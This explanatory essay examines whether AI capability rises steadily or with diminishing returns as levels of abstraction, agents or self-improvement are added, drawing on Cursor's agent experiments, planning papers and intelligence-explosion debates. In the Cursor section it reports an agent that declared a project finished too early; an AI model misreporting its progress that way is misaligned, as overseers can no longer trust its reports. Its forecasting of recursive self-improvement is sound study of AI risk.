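# Diminishing returns at higher levels of abstraction: does intelligence rise in step with improvements to the system?

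## What is the question, and what do its terms mean?

Engineers build artificial intelligence (AI) systems in levels. A level of abstraction is a layer of description or control that works on the outputs of the layer below and ignores their detail. The driver of a car deals with a steering wheel and pedals, and the mechanic with the parts behind them, to take the example that Serb and Prodromakis (2019), in *A system of different layers of abstraction for artificial intelligence*, give. AI systems stack up in much the same way, with plans over actions and programs that direct other programs. Nobody has settled how much each further level is worth. Perhaps each adds less capability than the one before it, which economists would call diminishing returns. Or perhaps capability can keep rising steadily for as long as builders keep improving the design. ("Capability" here means what a system can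 do on tasks that someone can score. That is narrower than intelligence in the everyday sense, but it is the part people can measure.)

Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, recently set hundreds of AI agents to write a web browser from scratch, in an experiment that Fortune (2026) likened to a software team. An agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing actions, using tools and reading the results. At first all the agents had equal standing and coordinated through a shared file. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for access to the file. They also stuck to small, safe edits and left the hard parts of the browser undone.

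So Cursor added a planner, and the design went through several versions, which Lin describes in *Towards self-driving codebases*. The version with a planner, a lead agent to carry out the plan, and workers under it solved many of the coordination problems, but the whole system ran only as fast as its slowest worker. Combining planning and supervision in one agent made things worse. That agent paused at random, did the workers' jobs itself, and declared the project finished too early. The version that lasted has a root planner that writes no code. When its job is too big, it appoints sub-planners, which can appoint their own, with workers at the lowest level.

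It is hard to know whether the sub-planners helped as much as the planner had. Lin credits them with increasing output and keeping a single planner from being overwhelmed on large projects, but reports no comparison of the same project with one tier of planners and with two. Cursor was also changing its models and instructions along the way. At least one addition did harm. An "integrator" agent, meant to check and merge everybody's work, became a bottleneck for hundreds of workers, and Cursor removed it.

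A smaller experiment measured the effect of a second addition. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tested a method that lets a language model (a model that reads and writes text) split up a long document and call copies of itself to handle the pieces. The copies answer directly when there is one level of calls, but can call further copies when there are two. Wang used a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) whose questions require combining nearly every entry in a long list. The model DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0% alone, 42.1% with one level of calls and 33.7% with two.

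The apparent large gain and the loss that followed are both uncertain. Each figure comes from one run of 20 questions, so the loss amounts to less than two questions. The 0% is partly due to the scoring, because in an early run the model found the answers but wrote them up at length instead of in the required format. Kimi K2, a model that scored 86.6% with no help, did worse with each level (60.0%, then 55.0%). Even the first level's effect varies by model, so there is no fixed value to compare the second level against.

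### Four kinds of level

The cases so far concern agents and copies of a model. "Level" has at least three other meanings in AI, and evidence about one kind of level may not apply to another.

In the oldest sense, a level of abstraction is a level of representation inside a neural network. A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units, arranged in layers and joined by adjustable connections. Each layer takes in the numbers that the previous one puts out and passes on new ones. Training adjusts the connections, over many examples, to reduce the network's errors. In a network that recognises images, early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to whole objects. The later layers count as levels of abstraction because they work on the earlier layers' outputs and drop their detail. Adding such a level makes the network deeper.

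Levels of skills and plans differ in how far ahead they look. In the robot-arm system of *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), an upper level plans a coarse route to the goal, treating each run of movements as one "macro-action". The first waypoint becomes the target for a lower level, which works out the individual movements. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) defines a level as whatever acts on a given time scale, keeps a limited-size summary of the level below, and sends that lower level occasional directives.

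Cursor's planners and workers form levels of organisation, where each level consists of whole agents and adding a level means adding managers. Levels of plans are different, because a single agent can hold a plan at three levels of detail without managing any other agent. The two are easy to confuse because managers usually plan.

Improvement can also happen at different levels. The computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart divided an organisation's activities into A, B and C (Doug Engelbart Institute, *The ABCs of Organizational Improvement*). A is the ordinary work, B is improving how people do A, and C is improving how they do B. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Vision in the Era of Agents*, describe similar levels for AI agents that work with images. At the lowest level, the agent follows a fixed workflow. At the second, it can revise the workflow during a task. At the third, it makes changes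 that last into later work, either to the model or to its scaffold, the program around the model that supplies tools, memory and instructions. The procedure for making those changes stays fixed at this level. At the highest level, the agent revises that procedure and then uses the revised version.

Chen and colleagues reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for the top level and place several methods already called by that name one level lower. Forecasters use the term more loosely, for any process in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next AI.

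One system can contain all four kinds. Each of Cursor's planners runs on a neural network with many layers, writes plans, and is part of an organisation. Lin's team supplied a level of improvement themselves by reading the logs and rewriting the design. Serb and Prodromakis count five levels in an AI system, from the physics of its components up to goals and behaviour, and they place all the layers of a neural network in a single level. So a claim such as "the tenth level adds little" is unclear unless we specify what we are counting as a level.

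### Shrinking gains, with and without a ceiling

A relation is linear when equal changes in input produce equal changes in output. The scales for both must be stated, because a different scale can turn a curve into a straight line. Lin describes Cursor's final design as giving linear scaling of token throughput (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). Throughput measures the volume of text, so the ability to build a browser may not have grown in proportion.

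Returns diminish when each further unit of input adds less than the one before. This does not imply that progress will run into a limit, though people often think it does. Suppose three systems each gain 1 point from their first improvement. In the first system, every later improvement also adds 1 point. In the second, each adds half as much as the previous one (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on). In the third, the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

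| Improvements so far | Total with equal gains | Total with halving gains | Total with gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.75 | 1.83 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.998 | 2.93 |
| 100 | 100 | just under 2 | 5.19 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | just under 2 | 7.49 |

The total of the halving gains (1, 1/2, 1/4, and so on) gets closer to 2 but never reaches it. After each step, the total is short of 2 by the size of the last gain, and the next gain covers only half of that. Gains like these are bounded, meaning they shrink so fast that their sum stays below a fixed limit.

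Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total has no upper limit. Grouping the terms shows why. One third and one quarter together come to more than 1/2. So do the four terms from 1/5 to 1/8, and the eight from 1/9 to 1/16. There is always another block worth more than 1/2, so the total eventually passes any number. But it takes 12,367 steps to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20. A builder who must put the same effort into every step might reasonably treat that as a practical limit, even though there is no limit in principle.

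Economists distinguish marginal returns, the amount that the latest unit of input adds, from cumulative returns, the total so far. "Diminishing" means that the marginal returns shrink. Whether the cumulative returns have a ceiling depends on how fast the marginal returns shrink.

That makes the evidence on levels hard to interpret, because experiments rarely test more than two or three. After three steps the two shrinking series stand at 1.75 and 1.83, a gap too small for most experiments to detect. Real results are also less regular than either series. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, trained a planner to write plans at one, two or three levels of detail for an agent to follow. On simulated household tasks similar to those in training, the agent's success rate rose from 0.26 with one level to 0.53 with two, then slipped to 0.50 with three. On household tasks unlike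 those in training, it rose almost linearly, from 0.24 to 0.38 to 0.51. On science tasks similar to those in training, the score fell from 0.53 to 0.50, then rose to 0.63. Even with one method and three test sets, the effect of adding a third level varied too much to predict what a tenth would do.

### Adding a level, or improving the ones already there

A builder can improve a system by adding a new level on top or by making the existing levels better. Serb and Prodromakis draw these as separate directions, with the levels stacked vertically and the capability within each level running horizontally. Returns can differ between the two directions, so a disappointing result in one doesn't rule out a better result in the other.

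Adding a level sometimes improves performance more than enlarging the existing system. Besides its robot-arm system, *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* describes one that pushes a T-shaped block to a target position in simulation. With one level of planning, it succeeded 84% of the time on short tasks, 55% on medium ones and 17% on long ones. With a second level, it succeeded 89%, 78% and 61% of the time. Enlarging the single-level system to the same overall size as the two-level one did not close the gap and sometimes lowered its score. The benefit of the second level also depended heavily on the task, as it added 5 percentage points on short tasks and 44 on long ones. There was no third level to compare it with.

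The quality of a level can matter more than its presence. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), a small model operated a desktop computer, first alone and then under a manager. Alone, it completed 9 of 36 tasks (25.0%). Under Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the best manager tested, it completed 21 (58.3%). Weaker managers helped only slightly. The arrangement was the same under every manager, so we can't say how much a manager adds without specifying which one.

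Cursor's later work counts mostly as improvement to the system, because it changed how the agents worked together without adding another tier of managers over the planners. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes a test in which the old and redesigned systems each had to rebuild SQLite, a database program, from its 835-page manual. Both had the same models, time allowance and basic division into planners and workers. The redesigned system used shared design documents, a neutral agent to settle clashes between edits, and several independent reviews of the code. After four hours, its runs passed 73% to 85% of a hidden test suite, while the old system's runs passed 11% to 77%. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the neutral agent and some of the reviewers are extra agents.

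The same test also shows how a scale can mislead. In one pairing, the old system saved changes to the code about 70 times as fast as the new one, but it performed so badly that Cursor paused it before the two-hour mark. By then it had produced more than 70,000 conflicts between edits. Measuring output by volume would have favored the wrong system. In another pairing, both systems eventually passed the entire suite, but the old one's database engine had 64,305 lines of code and the new one's had 9,908. They tie on the benchmark because it cannot record more than 100%, so a plateau in scores may reflect a limit of the test rather than of the system.

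### Why forecasters care

The answer bears on how fast AI could pass human ability, and how far beyond it AI might go, once AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) begins from a standard model in which the speed of improvement depends on the capability already reached:

speed of improvement = k × A^r

Here A is capability on some chosen scale, k is a constant, and r represents the returns. If r is 0, capability rises in a straight line over time. If r is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed at which it rises, so growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the model's curve reaches infinity at a finite date, though some limit would presumably flatten it first.

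The word "diminishing" is most misleading when r is between 0 and 1. In that range, doubling capability less than doubles the speed of improvement, so returns do diminish, but capability still grows faster than a straight line. With r at 1/2, it grows as the square of time. Forecasters disagree about whether the real value is above or below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* supports a value above 1, concluding that the feedback from AI improving its own software is probably strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research effort, and that dramatically better systems could then follow within months without any additional computing hardware.

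## Why do some forecasters expect each step to yield less, and what do others reply?

The disagreement over Forethought's r continues a much older one. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design better machines than people can. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Others have disputed this ever since. According to Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the claim is that machines' general intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for a long period, until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human.

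In most of this literature, a step is one generation of AI systems, designed by the previous generation, so the arguments may not apply to added layers or managers.

### What steady gains would require

Steady gains depend on a premise that the philosopher David Chalmers named the proportionality thesis. Thorstad quotes a version from a 2010 paper, which holds that increases in intelligence will "always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems". Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes a 2012 version that covers only a certain class of systems. Within that class, if one system is more intelligent than another by some amount δ, the best system it can design is also more intelligent by δ.

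Suppose that people build an AI system 10% more intelligent than themselves, on some agreed scale. If the thesis holds, that system can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on, so that after 50 generations the newest system is about 117 times as intelligent as the people who started. Now suppose instead that each percentage gain is only nine-tenths of the one before, so the gains run 10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on. After five generations the difference is modest, with intelligence at 1.61 times the starting level under steady gains and 1.48 times under shrinking ones. But with shrinking gains, intelligence never passes about 2.65 times the starting level, however many generations follow.

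The thesis makes four assumptions. First, intelligence can be measured on a scale that gives "proportionate" a meaning. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that exponential growth becomes a straight line if we measure intelligence logarithmically. Second, greater intelligence makes a system better at designing AI in particular. Third, this relation holds in each generation, at least until machines are far more intelligent than humans. Fourth, the generations come quickly, since a gain of 10% per century would be too slow to cause alarm.

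Chalmers offers little evidence for the thesis. He compares Alan Turing with an average person and suggests that a fairly small difference in design ability separated Turing, who designed a computer, from people who designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single point on a curve, taken from the start of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still available. Chalmers also conflates intelligence with skill at design, although plenty of intelligent people in Turing's day could not have designed a computer.

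Extrapolating from one stretch of a curve can go badly wrong. Thorstad gives the example of a 1960 model that extrapolated the accelerating growth of world population and projected an infinite population in 2026. These objections leave the proportionality thesis without much support, but to show that it is false, we need some reason to expect gains to shrink.

### Do the good ideas run out?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. After adjusting for inflation, US regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Walsh sees the same pattern in AI, where early gains came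 easily and later progress was very difficult. He adds that a system could improve itself forever and still gain only a limited amount, just as the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... never exceeds 1.

Both sides cite the history of computer chips. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. Thorstad cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so the industry kept up its pace only by spending far more. Yudkowsky observes that computing power grew faster than the investment in it.

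Both sides can be right. If the pace held steady while productivity fell eighteenfold, research effort must have grown about eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Over the same 43 years, the transistor count doubled about twenty times. Returns diminished in the sense that each new doubling took more effort, but the number of transistors per researcher rose enormously.

Yudkowsky then asks what would happen if the researchers ran on the chips they were improving. If human researchers take 18 months to double the speed of chips, researchers who think twice as fast would need 9 months for the next doubling, then four and a half for the one after that. The halving series now applies to the waiting times, so an unlimited number of doublings would fit within 36 months. Yudkowsky doesn't believe this literally, since physical limits would intervene. He is arguing that a rise in difficulty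 that human researchers could keep up with might not hold back researchers who are themselves getting faster.

Thorstad grants that artificial researchers would cope better than people with a large stock of existing knowledge, but replies that the easy discoveries would still be gone. That seems correct, but researchers whose ability grows fast enough can still make discoveries at an increasing rate as discoveries get harder. The main disagreement is therefore about whether difficulty or ability grows faster, since a small difference either way becomes a large one over many generations.

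Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves gave a more specific reason for the growing difficulty in a 2011 article that Walsh quotes. They argued that the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the "complexity brake" and expected it to slow the understanding of cognition.

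The complexity brake slows AI only to the extent that building intelligence requires understanding it. Yudkowsky notes that natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight or any theory, though it may have gone through 10^30 to 10^40 organisms. Engineers also train neural networks whose inner workings they only partly understand. So the brake probably slows efforts to explain intelligence more than efforts to build it. It could still slow AI if trial and error became too expensive and further progress had to come from insight.

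One of the strongest arguments, according to Walsh, is that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. He wrote in 2016 that deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but those systems had done nothing to improve deep learning, which people had improved with difficulty. AI systems could not write substantial programs then. Agents like Cursor's now can, so AI has some of the skills needed for AI research, and the gap Walsh described is narrower. How much narrower depends on how good AI is at inventing learning algorithms, which is a different job from writing a browser.

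The slowest part of the process may also limit progress. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a program without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the program will never run more than ten times as fast. Thorstad, who takes this point from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, applies it to the whole process of self-improvement, which needs minerals, factories and energy as well as ideas. A delay in any of these could hold up the whole process.

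Yudkowsky expects an intelligent system to look for ways around such obstacles and to start with whatever improvements produce gains soonest. In his example, a gain of 0.1% every hour is far better than a hundredfold gain that takes a year. If each gain builds on the last, the hourly gains compound to more than 6,000-fold over the same year. Steps could therefore get smaller while progress sped up, provided that the time each round of improvement takes shrank faster than the gains did. But that works only while there are quick improvements left to make, and greater intelligence doesn't speed up some physical steps, such as waiting for a chip factory's concrete to set.

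### Harder problems and small advantages

Even a much better system might achieve only a little more if its problems get harder quickly. Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, and for many problems that work grows steeply. The writer Ramez Naam has used this to argue against an intelligence explosion. In one of his models, a designer with an intelligence of 1 can build a system with an intelligence of 2, and the work of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. If every generation has the same time and hardware, successive systems reach about 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, and they never pass 4.

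Gwern Branwen, an essayist, disputes arguments of this kind in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam's series levels off because he fixes the amount of computation. If builders could keep adding hardware, they could continue past 4, though each doubling of intelligence would take more computation than the last. Returns would still diminish, but intelligence could keep rising until the hardware ran out.

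Gwern also objects that the discouraging results in complexity theory mostly concern exact answers in the worst case. A system that can use a nearly optimal answer avoids much of the difficulty. For example, finding the exact shortest route through a set of cities is a standard problem that becomes intractable as the number of cities grows. But by 2007, researchers had computed a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length.

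Some evidence suggests that performance responds weakly to computing power. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains on the usual measures.

Yudkowsky accepts this for a chess program whose design stays the same, but designs improve too. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was rated about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second. The later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion. Better design added about 500 points with about a fifth of the computing power. So diminishing returns to one property of a system, such as computing power, don't imply diminishing returns to all its properties together.

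Protein folding turned out to be a poor example for both sides. Naam used it to show how hard real problems are, while Yudkowsky imagined an AI learning to predict protein structures on its way to superintelligence. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a specialised network that could do little else, largely solved structure prediction. Evidently, how intractable a problem looks is a poor guide to how generally intelligent a system must be to solve it.

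Gwern's most distinctive reply is that a small advantage can be decisive. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3,358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, peaked at 2,882. Under the standard formula, Komodo would be expected to score about 94% of the points in a single game against him. If every game had a winner, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Similarly, investors and shipping companies have thin margins, so being 1% or 2% more efficient can be enough to beat their rivals. Such advantages also accumulate, because the winner has more to spend on the next round.

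This is a good reply to anyone who thinks diminishing returns would make advanced AI unimportant, but it isn't evidence that returns stay steady. *Complexity no Bar to AI* even includes an example of diminishing returns. A mouse has 284 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human has 113 times as many as a cat, but Gwern doubts that intelligence rises anywhere near in proportion. Larger brains evolved anyway, and humans eventually went to the moon. Whether returns diminish therefore depends on whether we measure ability or its consequences.

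### How close are the limits?

Another reason to expect shrinking gains is that intelligence may have a maximum. The AI researcher François Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an optimum. In his 2019 definition, as Thorstad summarises it, intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it starts with, what it has experienced and how hard it is to generalise from that experience. This efficiency has a limit because no learner can get more out of its experience than the experience contains. If a system needs 1,000 examples to learn a skill and an ideal learner would need 100, the system can become at most ten times as efficient at learning that skill.

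An optimal ratio limits how efficiently a system can learn, though, not how much skill it can acquire. A perfectly efficient learner could still learn more from more experience, and it could run faster or in more copies. So Chollet's bound is a strong reason to expect diminishing returns from better learning algorithms, but a weaker reason to expect them for capability as a whole. We also can't infer how far today's systems are from the optimum just because one exists.

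The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, quoted in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016), argues that the limit comes from how hard the world is to predict rather than from the learner. Intelligent decisions depend on predicting what will happen, he reasons, and small errors grow as a forecast reaches further ahead. Reducing those errors takes exponentially more computation, and in cases such as the weather it can also take exponentially more measurements, so past some point thinking harder no longer helps.

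Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to think that humans are near them. He cites a forecasting contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, with questions such as whether Greece would leave the European Union. The best participants ("superforecasters") predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. Some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on the contest, so they can't have been weighing exponentially more possibilities than everyone else.

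Better theories can also make more of the future predictable, as they did for weather forecasting, which had been largely guesswork. But Tetlock had earlier found that experts' long-range political forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers, and some political events may be impossible for anyone to predict that far ahead. Sotala's evidence shows that it was possible to predict better than the typical human forecaster, but it is harder to say how much better than the best human forecasters anyone could do.

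Yudkowsky thinks there is a great deal of room above human intelligence. He notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, that their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. In an earlier paper, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), he also argues that humans were the first species on Earth intelligent enough to build a technological culture, so we should expect to be close to the minimum intelligence for doing so, and it would be a strange coincidence if the maximum possible intelligence were in the same place.

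Walsh partly agrees. He sees no reason to think that human intelligence is at or near the limit, or that the limit is far beyond it. The coincidence argument makes it unlikely that progress will stop exactly at the human level, but it doesn't show whether progress would stop slightly above that level or far higher.

### What evolution suggests about the higher levels

Yudkowsky's main evidence for sustained gains is the evolution of the human brain. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, he argues, the later stages should have taken much longer. But by his figures, it took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. If returns had diminished strongly, he would also expect several other species to be close behind us, because the leader would have slowed and let the others catch up.

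He backs this up with a result from population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. If it spreads, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. In a population of 100,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and needs about 768 generations. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance is 0.6% and spreading takes nearly 7,700 generations. If the benefits of better brains had shrunk that much, evolution would have almost stopped improving brains.

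The fossil evidence is weaker than the mathematics. Yudkowsky admits that cognitive progress is hard to quantify from fossils, and that selection for intelligence probably intensified over time, so a shorter interval may have involved more evolutionary "effort". Part of our lead over chimpanzees may also come from a one-time gain, the ability to build up knowledge across generations. Thorstad's point about the Turing example also applies here, because this is one stretch of one curve. The record suggests that returns had not collapsed by the time evolution reached humans, but it is much weaker evidence about returns beyond that point.

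Yudkowsky's 2002 paper is more directly about levels of abstraction. He divides a mind into five levels, each built on the one below. The first is code, or neurons in humans. The second is the senses, which he calls sensory modalities, and the third is concepts, which the mind abstracts from experience. The fourth is thoughts, which are temporary structures made of concepts, as when someone combines "triangular" and "light bulb" to imagine a triangular light bulb. The fifth is deliberation, in which sequences of thoughts explain, plan and design. The middle levels resemble levels of representation in a neural network.

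Natural selection can optimise only so much per generation, and it has worked on vision for far longer than on deliberation. Yudkowsky infers that the newest adaptations are probably the least optimised. If so, the highest levels may have the most room for improvement. This supports improving the existing levels, but it gives no reason to think that a sixth level would be worth as much as the fifth.

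Yudkowsky puts more weight on how badly the levels fit together. Deliberation evolved on top of vision and memory and is fairly well adapted to them. Vision and memory evolved without deliberation, so they are poorly adapted to it. For example, we can't deliberately adjust how our brains store a memory. A human designer could rework the lower levels to suit the higher ones, but evolution can't plan several changes that are useful together and harmful separately.

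Much of this may not apply to current AI. Training usually adjusts all the layers of a neural network together, so the later layers are not added after the earlier ones, as deliberation was. The argument fits better when engineers add planners and managers to models that were trained without them. In that case, some of the gains might come from retraining the models to work with these additions.

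The same paper contains what Yudkowsky calls the ladder question, which is whether climbing one rung reveals enough new improvements to reach the next. An optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to make them faster, is an example of a system that gets stuck. It can speed up its own code, but it doesn't get better at finding improvements, so a second pass would achieve little.

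The answer to the ladder question can be yes even if the gains shrink at every rung, as long as each gain is enough to reach the next rung. Progress could also stop abruptly after a run of steady gains, if the next improvement needed an idea that the system couldn't have. Yudkowsky expects that most self-improving systems will soon either stall without human help or break through into rapid growth. But he concedes that nobody knows how capable a system must be to break through, and past performance is a poor guide if the rungs are unevenly spaced.

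### Which premises could experiments test?

Researchers could test the proportionality thesis if they replaced "intelligence" with scores on tasks. They could give each of a series of increasingly capable AI models the same time and hardware to improve a smaller AI system. If the improvements grew in proportion to the models' capability, that would support the thesis over the range tested. The experiment would also answer Thorstad's complaint that Chalmers mixed up intelligence with design ability, because it would measure the two separately.

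Economists can test whether ideas are getting harder to find by estimating how much research effort each successive improvement in AI algorithms has taken, and comparing that with how fast AI is adding to the supply of effort. To look for bottlenecks, they can record how much of a research project's time is spent waiting for hardware or for training to finish. Testing the ladder question requires a system that modifies itself over many rounds without human help. Researchers could then check whether later rounds produce kinds of improvement that the original system could not have found, since a higher score alone might come from using up the improvements that were visible at the start.

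Experimenters can test levels of abstraction by adding one at a time and comparing each new system with a version that lacks the added level but has the same computing power. They would have to do this separately for layers, plans and managers, because Yudkowsky's evolutionary argument doesn't show that these behave alike. They could also retrain the lower levels after each addition, to find out whether a disappointing result came from the new level or from a poor fit with the old ones.

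Other premises can't be tested yet. An experiment can show that a system has not yet hit a limit, but the distance to Chollet's optimum or Lawrence's horizon is much harder to measure. The question of who bears the burden of proof can't be settled by experiment either. Thorstad considers sustained explosive growth an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Yudkowsky thinks such judgements depend on which historical precedent we choose, and that people tend to choose the one that suits them. He would rather each side state what it thinks causes the gains and what observations would prove it wrong.

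## On what scale could intelligence rise in a straight line?

The proportionality thesis and any claim that gains in intelligence are shrinking both compare the sizes of those gains, which requires knowing more than which of two systems is better. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, gives the example of two people who score 6 and 4 out of 10 on a maths test. The first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to say that they are 50% better, or that their lead over the second is twice the second's lead over someone who scored 3.

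An ordinal scale only puts things in order. On an interval scale, equal differences also stand for equal amounts. Celsius is an interval scale, because a rise from 1°C to 2°C is as large as one from 2°C to 3°C. But 2°C isn't twice as hot as 1°C, since 0°C is only the freezing point of water. "Twice as hot" makes sense on a ratio scale such as kelvin, which starts from absolute zero. To call progress linear, we need at least an interval scale, since an ordinal scale has no equal steps.

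Benchmark scores rarely meet that standard. A forum post, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, uses the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 difficult maths problems. If a new model solves 60 more of them than the last one did, its score rises by 20 percentage points. The model may have become much better at maths in general, or it may have learned one skill that applies to 60 similar problems. It can even be unclear which of two models is better, because one may solve more of the ordinary problems while the other solves more of the hardest ones.

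### Elo ratings

The Elo ratings that chess players and chess programs share are closer to an interval scale. The gap between two players' ratings predicts the share of the points that the stronger one will win, counting a draw as half a point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Suppose a program starts level with an opponent who never improves, then gains 400 Elo points at a time. The first gain raises its expected score from 1/2 to 10/11, or odds of ten to one, and each further gain multiplies the odds by ten.

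| Rating gained | Odds against the opponent | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

Every column describes the same games, but the rating rises in a straight line while the odds rise exponentially. The expected score rises by about 41 percentage points, then 8, then 1, and can never pass 100%.

This weakens one piece of evidence from the previous section, the survey in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains at chess. The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that Elo is just the logarithm of a more basic quantity. In the Bradley-Terry model, which underlies Elo, each player has a strength, and the odds of winning are the ratio of the two players' strengths. Measured by strength, chess programs have improved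 exponentially. For example, if each doubling of computing power added 120 Elo points, it would also double a program's strength, so strength would rise in direct proportion to computing power.

Strength in this sense has a true zero, the strength of a player who always loses. But Lewis doubts that strength is the same as ability. The best chess programs would never lose to a human, which makes their odds close to infinite, largely because they never make the clear mistakes that humans make. Strength and ability differ even more outside games. A model that beats another in programming contests at odds of 1,000 to 1 isn't necessarily 1,000 times better at programming.

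### What survives a change of scale

The same problem affects the growth model in the first section, where the speed of improvement is k × A^r. Exponential growth has an r of 1, but on the logarithmic scale that Walsh mentioned, the same progress has an r of 0. Ord argues that returns can be increasing on one reasonable scale and diminishing on another. An estimate of r therefore means little unless we know how A is measured.

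Anything that rises without a break will rise in a straight line on some scale. So the claim that intelligence rises linearly is informative about the world only if we had a separate reason to choose that scale.

Changing the scale can even remove a ceiling. The halving gains in the first section (1, 1/2, 1/4, and so on) add up to a total that approaches 2 but never reaches it. But the number of times the remaining shortfall has halved goes up by one with every improvement, without limit. Engineers do something similar when they measure the average time between failures instead of reliability. A machine that works 99% of the time fails once in 100 uses, and one that works 99.9% of the time fails once in 1,000. Reliability can't go above 100%, and at that point the time between failures is infinite. Ord borrows a term from physics and calls this a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes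 from the choice of measure.

Changing the scale doesn't change the ranking of the systems, as long as better systems still score higher. Some conclusions about infinity also stay the same, but only between measures that Ord calls "similar", where neither can grow without limit unless the other does. A quantity and its logarithm are similar, so if one reaches infinity at a finite date, the other does too, though one can grow linearly when the other doesn't. Reliability and time between failures aren't similar, so both results can differ between them.

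### Putting many models on one scale

Psychologists who design tests use item response models, which work much like Elo ratings with the test questions as opponents. In the simplest version, the chance of a right answer depends only on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. Statisticians estimate both from which questions each person gets right.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted this method to AI, using whole benchmarks in place of single questions:

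expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The logistic function, σ, is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted C, D and a to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The models didn't all have to take the same tests, because results from models that took both an old benchmark and a new one link the two.

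The research institute Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. The index's zero and unit are arbitrary. GPT-5 scored about 2.65 in the original paper, but the index sets its score at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's at 130, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains. A 15% higher score therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The index also has no human baseline and no value that corresponds to artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

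The differences between scores are meant to be meaningful, but they depend on the logistic curve. If a is 1, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Lewis notes that other curves could fit the data just as well and would space the models differently. He considers this a fairly minor problem because the overall picture would look much the same. He is more concerned about the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, once shifted and stretched. Without that assumption, we can only use the data to rank the models.

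People also design new benchmarks to distinguish between current models, which may distort the scale further. Many tests of maths, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared around the same time as models trained to reason. Lewis suspects that this weighted the index towards what those models do best and made progress seem to speed up in 2024.

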